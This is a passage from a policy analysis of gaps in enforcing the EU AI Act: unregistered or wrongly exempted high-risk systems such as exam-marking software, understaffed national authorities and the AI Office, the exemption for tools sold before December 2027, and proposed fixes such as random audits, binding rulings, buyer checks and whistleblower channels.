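The law is also less clear when a provider never claimed the exemption. The first paragraph of Article 80 covers systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", which contains the exemption. Read literally, it leaves out such a provider, although the article's title is broader. An authority could still act under Article 79 if the tool endangers pupils' rights, or under Article 83 because the tool lacks a registration, a CE marking and a declaration of conformity. It could also seek a fine for breach of a provider's ordinary duties. But it would have to establish for itself what the tool is for, without a file in which the company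 admits that the use is listed in Annex III.

Providers who know nothing about the Act also end up outside the register. These providers could outnumber those who wrongly claim an exemption, judging by the Dutch health apps, most of which had no visible CE marking. A company whose software plainly marks exams would find it hard to deny that the Act lists this use as high-risk, so unregistered systems are probably most common among products with several possible uses.

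### Who would do the checking now

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine had clearly named both, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that Danes therefore had no national complaint route.

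By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts the authorities on a list published by the EU and concludes that member states complied. Most of these authorities are probably existing bodies that supervise particular products or sectors. A lift inspectorate may be competent to deal with AI in lifts, but it will not look for exam software. CMS itself warns that so many authorities could apply the Act inconsistently.

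The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* mentions possible infringement proceedings against countries that fail to name an authority, but an authority that has been named may still lack staff. Governments must give their authorities enough permanent experts and report on the authorities' resources to the Commission every two years, but comparable figures for national budgets or numbers of AI inspectors do not seem to be public. The Commission's first review of these resources is due by August 2028, eight months after the duties for listed uses begin.

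Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, has been the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office would handle the case if OpenAI sold the exam tool, but a national authority would handle it if a start-up built the same tool on OpenAI's model.

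The Office can go beyond what Article 80 provides for by making a company's commitments legally binding and imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It must also publish its decisions finding non-compliance, including the company's name, which would give other providers their first real examples of what breaks the rules. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the Office to look into it, but the Office may take four months to say whether it will. The request has to go through the country's contact point, which makes the process difficult for a country that has not set one up.

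Staffing is a problem in Brussels as well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. AI Founders, a Czech website, reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. In the meantime, it expects checks to follow complaints instead of being systematic or random. That seems likely, and it would favour providers whose mistakes nobody notices. The amending regulation calls for "adequate" resources for the AI Office without specifying an amount. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

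There is still time to improve this before December 2027. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, had enforcement priorities and cooperation between authorities on its September agenda.

### Tools sold before December 2027

An authority could correctly conclude that the exam tool is high-risk and still be unable to enforce the high-risk duties. If the company had sold the tool to a single school in November 2027, those duties would not apply until the design changed significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully sold unit exempts all later units of the same "type and model". The company could therefore keep selling the tool to new schools for years without meeting those duties.

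The rule is easier to apply to a lift than to software that changes every month. The company might replace the language model behind the tool, add a second exam subject or adjust how strictly the tool marks. Replacing the model looks like a significant change of design, since it could alter every mark, but the company will make that judgement first and does not have to register its conclusion. To challenge it, an authority would need to know which version the company was selling in November 2027 and how it differs from today's. Authorities could reduce this problem by asking providers now to keep dated copies of their technical documents and sales pages, though companies with more to hide would be less likely to cooperate.

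The only firm end date is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. This deadline would probably cover a tool made for a national exam board. Whether it covers a tool made for state schools may depend on how each country organises them. A tool sold only to private schools could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

### What could make detection more likely

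Random audits of exempted systems would be the most direct improvement. Article 80 already lets authorities carry out "appropriate checks" using the register. They could start by requesting the provider's file and open a formal evaluation only if it raises doubts, since a provider chosen at random might argue that the authority has no "sufficient reason" for one. At two days each, 200 checks would occupy two people for a year. If 10% of the exemptions in the sample were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. One sample could serve the whole EU, so the cost per country would be very small. The main objection is that audits would miss unregistered systems and give providers another reason to stay off the register. Authorities should therefore also sample products from outside the register, for example from schools' purchasing records.

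Publishing the reasoning would mean restoring the short summary that legislators deleted in July. Competitors, teachers and researchers could use it to spot bad arguments without waiting for an inspector. The provider has already written the full version for its file. At the €32 an hour that the Commission's cost study assumed for a firm's own labour, a summary that took four hours would cost €128 per system. Even at several times that rate, deleting it saved little. Providers can explain why a tool's task is preparatory without revealing how the tool works, so the summary need not expose trade secrets. A more serious objection is that companies would copy whatever wording seemed to escape attention. Copied wording would at least be easy to search for, and one successful challenge could then expose many other exemptions.

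Advance rulings would help honest providers most. Authorities may already give advice, especially to smaller companies, but the Act does not make that advice binding. A binding ruling would take an expert perhaps two days, and a fee could cover the expense. Because the authority would rely on the company's description of its tool, the ruling should lapse if the description proves false or the tool changes. Companies might also apply in the most lenient country, unless other authorities had to agree to the ruling. A stronger objection for the next year or two is that many countries do not yet have anyone to issue the rulings.

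Requiring customers to check a system's risk tier would be the best way to find unregistered systems. Public bodies already must not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the register, but they only have to tell the provider or distributor. Requiring them to tell the authority as well would cost almost nothing. Legislators could extend the duty to any organisation that buys software for a listed use. The buyer would look up the product and report a missing entry, which might take an hour per purchase. Small schools and employers would complain about the paperwork, with some justification, and many would accept whatever the seller told them. But the duty could work even if customers knew little about AI, because a missing entry is much easier to recognise than a bad legal argument.

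Whistleblowers already have legal protection, since Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Commission has also opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers. An employee could supply evidence that the company knew its tool was high-risk and chose the exemption anyway, which is what an inspector is least likely to find. The channel costs little to run, although someone has to investigate the reports, including mistaken or malicious ones. But in a company of 20 people, perhaps three know how the classification was decided, so the managers could easily guess who reported it. A legal remedy for dismissal may not be much comfort to someone who has already lost the job.
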